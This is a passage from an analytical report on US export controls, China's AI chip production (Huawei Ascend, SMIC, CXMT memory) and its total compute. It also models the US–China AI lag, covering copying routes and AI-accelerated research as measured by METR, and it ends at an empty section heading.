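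Beijing could also try to get the rule changed. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Garcia Herrero expects the outcome to depend on talks before the US-China trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, and thinks China's control of rare earths gives it a lot of leverage.

### Moonshot's forecast

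Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects this to become a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. A company in Moonshot's position has an interest in looking badly affected when BIS is deciding on licences, but its release schedule is a more direct measure of how much the chips matter than any national total.

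If the time to develop a model is inversely proportional to a company's compute, a company that lost 23% of its compute would need just under eight months to develop a model that would otherwise take six. It would have to lose half its compute for the time to double. Moonshot's forecast therefore suggests that it depends on rented chips much more than the Chinese industry as a whole does, or that its overseas chips do work that its domestic ones can't.

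The effect on the lag depends on how good each annual model is. If each came as close to the frontier as Moonshot's six-monthly models do now, the company's newest model would on average be six months old instead of three, so its average lag would grow by three months and then stay there. If each model improved on the last by only as much as now, Moonshot would progress half as fast and fall further behind every year. Something in between seems more likely, since the company would have more time to work on each model but no more chips. China's overall lag would grow less than Moonshot's if other Chinese companies released good models between Moonshot's.

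By early December the rule had been in force for only two and a half weeks, so neither this forecast nor the possible further delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is evidence of its effects so far. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), Chinese companies may also adapt by training on the chips they have in China and using rented ones to serve customers, work that is easier to spread over small sites.

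### What Asian data centres did next

Companies began to change their data-centre plans before the February deadline. Downing (2026) reported in early November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia had already begun to limit its cloud partners' Chinese business by requiring that 51% of their business be non-Chinese. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that after the rule came out, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and banks put loans for related projects on hold. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

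Malaysia has the most to lose. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that it attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45% of the country's data-centre capacity has Chinese owners or tenants. Even so, the government told 117 approved projects to comply with the American rule. It also advised data centres to stop serving seven companies on a US blacklist, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

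Many owners are now offering the capacity to American customers. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites an index that put the rent for a B300, one of Nvidia's best chips, at $7.72 an hour in late October and $7.19 a month later. That is still 58% more than a year earlier, and new chips take six months or more to arrive, so the owners should find renters. If those renters are American AI companies, the rule will widen the compute gap by moving chips from Chinese developers to their American competitors.

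The price of a B300 server on Shenzhen's grey market rose to up to $3.4 million in late November, from the $2.8 million that Downing reported about two weeks earlier. Renting eight B300 chips abroad costs about $500,000 a year, so the highest Shenzhen price would cover almost seven years' rent. Chinese companies clearly don't regard domestic chips as equivalent, since some buyers pay this much for foreign ones.

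### Do the controls backfire?

Supporters of the controls can cite these prices, Moonshot's forecast, and the founder of DeepSeek, who says his company trails the Americans because it lacks compute. King calculates that China will own less than 5% as much AI compute as the United States in 2026. American demand and Beijing's refusals of foreign chips contribute to that gap, but it would be hard to explain without the controls.

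The measured lag is less helpful to supporters of the controls. It has averaged about seven months since 2023 and shows no clear upward trend after four years of controls. Supporters reply that the controls were never tight, since Chinese companies could buy H20s, rent chips in Malaysia or buy from smugglers. This is plausible, but it means that their strongest claim, that tight controls would leave China far behind, is largely untested. The November rule is the best test so far, if BIS enforces it.

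Critics argue that export controls speed up China's switch to its own chips, because a company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that the rollout of Chinese chips "seemingly accelerated" as the controls tightened, and that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. Both this and the shift of Chinese research towards efficiency fit the argument, but a boom in AI would have raised demand for Chinese chips anyway.

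The events of 2025 are a better test of what drives China to replace American chips, because Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April and allowed them again in July. When sales stopped, Alibaba and ByteDance moved training to Nvidia chips abroad, so the ban did not simply push them to Huawei. When sales resumed, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip. Beijing's policy of self-reliance therefore drives substitution even when American chips are available, and lifting the controls now would probably not stop it. Critics can fairly answer that the controls helped persuade Beijing that American supplies were unreliable, and that allowing sales again did not change its view.

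The controls on chipmaking equipment also limit how far a chip ban can backfire. A ban creates demand for Chinese chips, but SMIC can meet that demand only as fast as it can expand production with the machines it can get. If the equipment controls work, Huawei can get more orders while Chinese AI companies still have too few chips.

Both sides could be right over different periods. Losing Nvidia chips immediately reduces a Chinese developer's computing power, while Huawei needs years to turn the extra money and experience it gains into a competitive chip made in large numbers. If American companies reach AGI within two or three years, the controls will probably have increased China's delay. If AGI takes ten years, the controls may by then have helped China build a chip industry that Washington can no longer restrict.

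## Chips made in China and the total computing power they yield

Huawei designs China's best AI chips, but it relies on other companies to print the circuits, make the memory and assemble the parts. The scarcest part limits how many chips it can finish. Until recently, foreign suppliers made up the shortfall. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's stocks of both will soon run out, so it now depends much more on Chinese factories.

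### Printing the circuits

A chip factory uses light to print circuits onto a silicon wafer, and a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls stop it from selling them to China. SMIC therefore uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. To print lines finer than a single exposure allows, SMIC exposes the same layer several times with slightly offset patterns. Each extra exposure takes machine time and must line up almost perfectly with the last, so each machine produces fewer wafers and more chips have faults.

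With this method SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC fits 224 million with the process it uses for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Epoch AI expects both manufacturers to improve and TSMC to keep its roughly twofold lead until at least 2030.

China is trying to develop its own EUV machines. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype light source that it says has 90% Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that its output is 15 watts. Commercial machines use at least 250 watts, so an exposure at 15 watts would take about 17 times as long. The company promises a commercial product in three to five years. But a light source is only one part of an EUV machine, and *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build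 a viable machine within a decade. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that an earlier Chinese EUV prototype had not produced any chips by August.

China is further along with DUV. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun to produce its own advanced DUV machines for limited commercial use. However, James puts planned output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. A South Korean specialist whom Jo interviewed had not yet heard of any factory using an earlier Chinese DUV machine for mass production.

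SMIC's existing machines also need foreign spare parts and maintenance. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an August 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that foreign companies still have about three quarters of China's market for chipmaking equipment. Sales by the five largest Chinese suppliers have been growing by 36% a year, while those of the five largest foreign suppliers have shrunk slightly. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing restricted machines in China. If the bill passes and both countries comply, SMIC's output could fall before Chinese suppliers are ready to replace the foreign ones.

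### Getting enough working chips

The share of chips that work is called the yield. It falls quickly as chips get larger, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model,

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area)

In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of a factory's 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chips work, only 12% of its 800-square-millimetre chips would. The 910C contains two dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each, and by the same calculation 18% of them would work. Huawei's new Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, which would raise the yield to 35%. Huawei probably made them smaller for this reason, although a smaller die also does less computing.

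SMIC may already be doing better than this example. In 2025 MERICS cited reports that the 910C's yield had risen from 20% to 40%, compared with about 60% for large AI chips at the world's leading manufacturers. But TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was SMIC's. According to McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Huawei obtained nearly three million dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 in breach of American controls.

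Even with poor yields, processor dies are probably no longer the scarcest part. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will reach 80,000 in 2027. Making the Ascend chips in its baseline forecast would take at most 20,000 wafers a month. Rhodium Group calculates that China could make enough dies for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 if yields are very poor and AI gets a quarter of the capacity. If the yield is 50% and AI gets half the capacity, the total would be over 6 million. But Huawei can only sell that many if it also has enough memory for them.

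### The memory shortage

An AI chip constantly reads a model's parameters from memory, and it sits idle if they arrive too slowly. High-bandwidth memory avoids this because thousands of very short wires connect it to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea have about 85% of the market, and Micron of the United States has the rest. Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of this memory before the US export ban of December 2024 took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

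China's main hope for domestic high-bandwidth memory is CXMT, its largest memory manufacturer. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to this memory at the end of 2025, and will devote 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. In 2026, Chinese high-bandwidth memory should be enough for only about 240,000 Ascend chips. CXMT's technology is also about two generations behind, and Rhodium Group calls its plans for mass production unproven. But CXMT has money to expand, because ordinary memory has become expensive and the company went public in July.

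Huawei has worked around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR, which seems to use slower, ordinary memory, handles the first stage of serving a model, processing the user's prompt. The chip can process many tokens at once at this stage, so it does a lot of computing for each parameter it fetches from memory. The 950DT has high-bandwidth memory for the second stage, generating the answer one token at a time. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 are 950PRs. Huawei would have made far fewer chips if it had made only 950DTs.

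### Assembling chips, clusters and software

Packaging, which joins the processor dies and memory into one device, is more important for Huawei than for Nvidia because Huawei can't rely on smaller transistors to make its chips faster. Huawei plans to double the performance of its Ascend chips in each of the next two generations, up to the Ascend 970 in late 2028, while SMIC's transistor density rises by only about 20%. The rest of the gain has to come from larger dies or more of them in each package. If one part of a larger package fails, Huawei loses more working silicon.

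China is strong in chip packaging and can still import many of the tools for it. Huawei therefore hopes to stack processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. But AI chips are much larger and hotter, which makes stacking them harder, and the first Ascend with LogicFolding is not due until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell AI chips with stacked processors, made with a far finer process, in 2028.

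Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, and the new Atlas 950 SuperPoD is supposed to link 8,192. Nvidia connects 72 in a rack, where every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed at the same time. In the SuperPoD, distant chips have to share connections, so a job runs well only if the software keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works.

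Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but even with Huawei's engineers on site it couldn't complete a run, and it went back to Nvidia. This problem looks easier to solve than the memory shortage, since it should shrink as more companies use the chips. In the unconfirmed transcript of his May meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder said that Chinese chips could lose their reputation for bad software within a year, according to 虎嗅网. He thought the only real bottleneck was production capacity.

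### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

On paper, Huawei's two new chips compare with Nvidia's B300 as follows:

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second (thousand trillion) | 2 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 144 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |

The B300 computes almost seven times as fast as the 950DT but reads memory only twice as fast. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, both chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT is therefore a reasonable chip for writing answers, which depends mostly on bandwidth, but a poor one for training.

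The 950 processes 8-bit numbers about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. It is also slower than the 910C, Huawei's chip from the year before the 950. McGuire suspects that Huawei struggled to make the 910C without TSMC.

Huawei also makes fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s in computing power, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). Nvidia expects that much revenue in about eight days of the quarter that ends in January.

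### Is Huawei falling further behind?

McGuire predicted in December 2025 that Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia. He estimated that if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, they would have 5.3% of the processing power of Nvidia's output that year, according to The Wire China. He expected the share to drop to 4% in 2026 and about 2% in 2027, even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. This was a generous scenario. In his median scenario, Huawei made half as many chips and its share fell to 1% in 2027.

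McGuire was arguing for export controls, but newer figures largely support his estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches his generous scenario. Its 2026 estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between his two scenarios, and its estimate of Huawei's share is close to his 4%.

The forecast for later years depends on memory. Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output would be only about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. The comparable share for 2026 is about 0.5%, because the 4% figure also includes chips with foreign or ordinary memory. Huawei is therefore catching up in chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, but too slowly to replace the foreign memory it is about to lose. This makes McGuire's 2% for 2027 plausible, though Huawei could exceed it with more smuggled memory or more chips like the 950PR.

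Memory should constrain Huawei less by 2028. Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026, but Nvidia's chips will do nine times as much computing per gigabyte as Huawei's, up from about three times. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, which would be a large increase but still less than a fifth of what Nvidia should produce in 2028.

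Bernstein Research, an investment research firm, is much more optimistic. According to Forkast, Bernstein forecasts that Chinese companies will supply 55% of China's AI chips by 2027 and have more capacity than the country needs by 2028. The 55% share doesn't contradict McGuire, since Huawei can dominate a market that Nvidia has largely left and still make only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia. A surplus by 2028 is harder to believe while China's leading AI companies say they are short of compute.

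### What Chinese chips already do

Chinese chips took over serving, which means running trained models for users, before they took over pre-training, the initial stage of training that needs thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks. Reinforcement learning combines serving and training work, since the model has to generate answers before the developer can train it on them.

By December 2026 companies had reported using Chinese chips for all three stages:

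| Model | Chinese chips | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | 50,000, make not stated | All training |
| Xing4.1-Preview (China Telecom) | 8,192 Ascend 910C | All training, and serving |
| Seed-OSS (ByteDance) | Not stated | Initial training |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,000 Ascend 910C | Further training by a Huawei-led team |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Ascend | Serving |
| MiniMax M4 | Ascend 950DT and Alibaba M890 | Serving, and probably part of reinforcement learning |
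| Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba M890 | Serving |

DeepSeek has published the best data on serving. In April it warned that V4 would have limited capacity until Huawei's 950 chips arrived later in the year, according to the South China Morning Post. On 1 December it released the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips for large numbers of users. *AI周报|DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (郑, 2026) reports that with prompts of about 98,000 tokens, users typically wait 0.28 seconds for the first token and then get about 138 tokens a second. Each chip brings in 118 yuan (about $17.60) an hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. If a chip costs $20,000, it would earn back its price in about seven weeks of constant use, not counting electricity and other equipment. Chinese chips are evidently good enough to run a profitable AI service.

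How MiniMax used Chinese chips for M4 is less clear. Eastmoney's *MiniMax发布3T级开源旗舰M4 已在国产芯片超节点上推理部署* (2026) describes the Huawei and Alibaba chips as running the finished model. 郑 adds that MiniMax used them to help train a model of this size, and that running M4 on Chinese chips allowed the company to do more reinforcement learning. Most likely, the Chinese chips ran the model to generate answers during reinforcement learning. Neither report describes them being used for M4's initial training.

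MiniMax also says that M4 produces 1,589 tokens a second on each 950DT, as many as rival models produce on Nvidia's GB300 systems. This compares different models as well as different chips, so it doesn't show that the chips are equally fast. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports that M4 keeps some of its working memory on solid-state drives to work around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. M4 also uses only about 0.2% of the earlier text at each step, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), published in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Much of the speed therefore comes from the model's design, which American developers could copy. MiniMax's founder gave M4 only 50 out of 100 and blamed a lack of compute.

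Chinese chips are catching up more slowly in training than in serving. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with serving but were struggling with training. According to a Shenzhen city government announcement described in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026), the team had just adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4 Pro on 1,000 chips. This is a technical achievement, but further training takes much less compute than building the model did. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) found that a growing number of Chinese labs were trying to move earlier stages of training to Chinese chips.

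LongCat-2.0 and Xing4.1 show that Chinese chips can handle a complete training run, after DeepSeek failed to do one on them with R2. China Telecom livestreamed its training system for three days. But Xing4.1 is fairly small, using 17 billion parameters per token to M4's 66 billion, and its engineers had to adapt its design to the Ascend's weaknesses. Chinese companies have yet to show that they can train a model as good as M4 or Kimi K3 on Chinese chips at a reasonable cost.

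### China's total compute

Huawei is only one source of China's compute. The following is a rough estimate of what Chinese companies gained from every major source in 2026, in H100 equivalents:

| Source | Added in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 880,000 | Epoch AI's median estimate |
| Other Chinese chip designers | 220,000 | Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI compute |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 220,000 to 500,000 | $11 billion of suspicious server imports |
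| Computing rented abroad | 390,000 to 480,000 | 23% of the total |
| **Total** | **1.7 to 2.1 million** | |

The estimate for smuggled chips is a range because they could be as fast as an H100 or, like Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, more than twice as fast. The rented share is the Institute for Progress's estimate for all Chinese compute, and the share for new capacity may be different. Licensed imports were too small to make much difference.

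Chinese statistics roughly agree with this sum. Chi and Xu report that China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September, 146% more than a year earlier. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese statistics of this kind usually do, China had the equivalent of 2.6 million H100s, 1.6 million of which it had added in the past year. For comparison with that increase, the first three rows of the table add up to between 1.3 and 1.6 million.

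The United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Rhodium Group. If American data centres receive 75% of Nvidia's 2026 output, they will gain the equivalent of about 17 million H100s, eight to ten times China's total. American companies also use AI chips designed by Google and Amazon, so the ratio for new compute is probably above ten to one. King's estimate of the compute China owns, excluding what it rents, implies a ratio of more than twenty to one.

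The gap will probably widen for a few years. In 2028, Nvidia could produce the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s, while Huawei could produce the equivalent of about a million using Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Even if other sources brought China's total to 3 million, American data centres would add about 25 times as much that year. Many things could change this ratio, including a serious electricity shortage in America or a new decision by Beijing to import Nvidia chips. In the 2030 scenario, China would begin to narrow the gap.

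For a single developer the gap can be just as large. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-class chips in May 2026, according to the transcript that 虎嗅网 published, and its founder, Liang, said this was an order of magnitude behind the leading American companies. The gap may be even larger, because the largest American data centre alone already had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s in late 2025, according to McGuire, almost 14 times DeepSeek's total. DeepSeek was also getting 16,000 Huawei 950 chips, but on paper these equal only about 8,000 H100s.

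Liang reportedly also said that the largest American models use 800 billion parameters per token, while Chinese companies can manage only tens of billions. Training a model with 800 billion active parameters takes about 12 times as much compute as training M4 on the same amount of data. Rhodium Group cites his view that the chip shortage also weakens China's talent, because researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and learn less.

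Still, China has enough chips for very large training runs. A ninth of Huawei's 2026 output, or about 100,000 H100 equivalents, would provide 240 million chip-hours in 100 days. DeepSeek trained V3 with 2.8 million chip-hours. Weaker software would waste some of those hours, but a company with that many chips could train a far larger model than V3. The shortage is a bigger problem when a company needs the same chips for research and for serving customers.

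### Electricity and money

China has far more electricity for AI than it can use. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 it could supply 280 gigawatts to data centres, more than double the projected American figure. Most of its coal plants run well under half the time, so it could start by using them more. Huawei's chips reduce this advantage, since its CloudMatrix system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's equivalent for the same computing. With CloudMatrix, 280 gigawatts would yield about as much computing as 110 gigawatts would with Nvidia's system.

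But all of Huawei's 2026 chips would need only about 2 gigawatts, assuming a Blackwell chip uses 2 kilowatts with its share of cooling. Cheap and plentiful power lets China use inefficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. It could become a real advantage in the 2030s if Chinese factories make enough chips by then and American companies are still waiting for power plants and grid connections.

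Rhodium Group estimates that American companies also spent five times as much as Chinese companies on AI data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Chinese investors are now putting in larger sums. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, and the chip designer Biren about $510 million. The latest state fund for the chip industry has $47.5 billion.

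More money would help Chinese AI companies less than these figures suggest. McGuire thinks they spend so little mainly because they can't get enough chips. DeepSeek's $12 billion would buy 600,000 Ascend 950DTs at $20,000 each, but Huawei will probably make only about 320,000 in 2026. In the short run, extra money would mostly let DeepSeek buy chips that would otherwise go to other Chinese companies.

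## Whether the delay stays constant or grows

American companies gained about ten times as much compute in 2026 as Chinese ones, and the ratio will probably rise for a few years. It could rise without lengthening China's delay behind the United States in reaching AGI, because the delay also depends on how fast each side's effective compute grows and how much of the American companies' work Chinese companies can copy.

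### A formula for the delay

Take the leader's effective compute today as 1. After t years it is e^(Gt), where e is about 2.718 and G is the leader's growth rate. If G is 2.48, for example, effective compute grows 12-fold in a year. The follower starts with a fraction r of the leader's effective compute and grows at its own rate G′, so after t years it has r × e^(G′t). It matches the leader's level of time t after a delay of L years, when

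r × e^(G′(t + L)) = e^(Gt)

Solving for L gives

L = [ln(1/r) + (G − G′)t] / G′

Here ln is the natural logarithm, ln(1/r) is the leader's initial advantage, and (G − G′)t is what the leader adds to it in t years. Dividing their sum by G′ gives L, the forward-looking lag at time t, which is the time the follower needs to make up that combined advantage.

If the follower starts with a tenth of the leader's effective compute (r = 1/10) and both amounts grow 12-fold a year, G and G′ are equal. The second term is then zero, and L stays at 2.30/2.48 years, or about 11 months. If the follower's compute grows only 8-fold a year (G′ = 2.08), the follower matches the leader's present level in about 13 months. It matches the level the leader reaches two years from now about 18 months after the leader does. The delay keeps growing by a little over two months a year.

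These rates are illustrative but plausible. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, as they did up to 2023, they multiply effective compute by 2.8 a year. For effective compute to grow 12-fold a year, the leader then has to increase its actual compute about fourfold a year. The follower needs a 2.8-fold increase to reach 8-fold growth. China's official statistics show its AI computing power growing about 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026, though a national total is only a rough guide to what the best company can use.

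The initial gap has a limited effect on the delay because it enters the formula as a logarithm. If both sides' effective compute grew 12-fold a year, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's effective compute would be 22 months behind, only twice as far as a follower with a tenth. The follower's growth rate matters much more. If the follower with a tenth grew only fourfold a year, it would reach the leader's year-two level 39 months after the leader did.

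The measured lag of about seven months is shorter than either example. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year on both sides, that lag would mean the follower has almost a quarter of the leader's effective compute, but the chip figures suggest a tenth or less. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check on whether the delay is growing. Between January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, the best Chinese score rose by 17.6 points and the best American score by 19.8. If each point represents the same proportional gain in effective compute, China advanced at 89% of the American rate, and the delay grew by about six weeks a year. But most scores have a margin of error of about two points, so the delay may have stayed constant.

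### What copying adds

The main thing missing from the formula is copying. It assumes that a follower gets to the leader's level by building up the same effective compute, and leaves out distillation, leaks and theft. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple way to include them. His model is about actors who want a substitute for an AI model that its developer withholds. They can develop one themselves, steal the original, distil it, or wait for a rival to release something similar. Each route has a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time, λ (lambda), so on its own it takes 1/λ on average. If the routes are independent, the chances add up:

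average wait = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

For example, a follower might take an average of 18 months to develop a model itself or 12 months to distil one, while a rival might take an average of 24 months to release an equivalent. If the follower pursued all three routes at once, the first would succeed after 5.5 months on average. If the leader made distillation impossible, that average would rise to about 10 months.

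The sum makes copying look too easy. A constant chance of success means that a company could finish a frontier model on its first day, which it can't. The routes also depend on each other, since a company needs chips both to develop a model and to distil one, and Commey's model excludes shocks that hit several routes at once, such as the American rule on rented computing. Still, the model explains how Chinese companies could stay seven months behind with so few chips, and why closing one route would lengthen the delay without ending the pursuit.

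Copying can also keep the delay from growing. If a follower can reproduce any released model within a year, it can't fall much more than a year behind the leader's public models, even if its own research grows more slowly. This holds only while the follower has enough chips to train a model of the required size and the leader keeps releasing its best work.

### Why a slower follower still arrives

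The argument for expecting China to reach AGI regardless of its lag is that AGI is a fixed level of ability, which doesn't rise when the leader passes it. As long as the follower's effective compute keeps growing at some positive rate, L is finite.

In an extreme case, the leader reaches AGI in two years by growing its effective compute 12-fold a year, while the follower starts with a tenth as much and never adds another chip. If better methods halve the compute the follower needs every eight months, it still reaches AGI, but five years after the leader, which is a very long delay by this industry's standards.

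The most obvious objection is that AGI may require more compute than China's chips can deliver. In the example, AGI requires 144 times the leader's present effective compute, so a follower with a tenth of that compute and no new chips needs a 1,440-fold gain from better methods alone. Such gains may not exist, since much of the past improvement came from a single change, the switch to transformers. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't inherently require a giant data centre, but nobody knows how to build anything that efficient.

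The objection is much weaker if China's compute grows at all. If it grew by only 50% a year, far more slowly than in 2026, it would be 17 times as large after seven years, and better methods would have to contribute an 84-fold gain instead of a 1,440-fold one. If methods kept improving at their past rate, they would reach that gain in a little over four years. For AGI's compute requirements to shut China out permanently, Chinese chip production would have to stagnate and methods would have to stop improving well short of what China needs.

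Another objection is that a system might reach professional level only when thousands of copies work together, checking each other's work and trying many approaches, and that a country short of chips might not be able to run them. At the speed MiniMax reports for M4, the roughly 320,000 950DT chips that Huawei will make in 2026 could produce about 500 million tokens a second. If each agent writes at 138 tokens a second, the speed DeepSeek offers its users, the chips could run about 3.7 million agents at once. If AGI needed a hundred times as much computing per token as M4, they could still run 37,000.

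This calculation is generous because it uses a company's own speed figure for an unusually efficient model and assigns every chip to the same job. Even so, 37,000 tireless professionals would be plenty for a large research programme, but would add little to an economy of China's size. A shortage of chips for running AGI would therefore limit China's gains from AGI more than its ability to build it.

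The remaining objection is that growth may stop, possibly for everyone. The non-profit evaluator METR tracks AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Early in 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that the time horizon was growing tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of developers' compute and could no longer grow faster than the rest.

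The slowdown had not arrived by November. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

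A general slowdown would hold back the leader too. If AI progress stopped everywhere just short of AGI, China would fail to reach it, but so would the United States, and China would catch up. Losing foreign chips, memory and machine maintenance at the same time might stall China alone for some years, and so might an order from Beijing.

Chinese companies have begun to set limits of their own. According to 郑, DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December that requires a company ethics committee to approve the release of model weights above a certain risk level. The policy restricts release rather than training, so DeepSeek could continue its own research. Its Chinese competitors would lose more because they learn from the models it publishes.

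### When AI does the research

The calculations so far treat the leader's growth rate G as constant, but recursive self-improvement would make it rise. An AI model that can write code, design experiments and interpret the results helps its developer find better methods sooner. Those methods produce a more capable model, which speeds up the next round of research. According to Qian, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, aims to have AI build its own successor without human help in 2028. Qian also describes a widespread American view that whoever starts this loop first wins. In this view, the lead compounds, and a follower with few chips can't respond in time.

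Partial automation of research is already common, though full automation is some way off. The best public evidence about its effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying estimate as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

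Doubling the overall pace takes a great deal of AI help. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the result. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to supply all the extra growth, so they must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress rises with the square root of labour:

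research speed-up = √(labour speed-up)

Methods that improve two to three times as fast therefore require four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each further gain then takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa (2026) argues from this that coding agents alone give a speed-up of more than two. These numbers are very different, but they measure somewhat different things, since Cotra's covers everything a researcher does and Kwa's is only a lower limit.

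If Cotra's labour estimate is right, the loop has started strongly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027. The group cites METR's findings as the biggest single reason (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Its most bullish member had previously given even odds that such a system would arrive before 2029.

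### How solid the evidence of acceleration is

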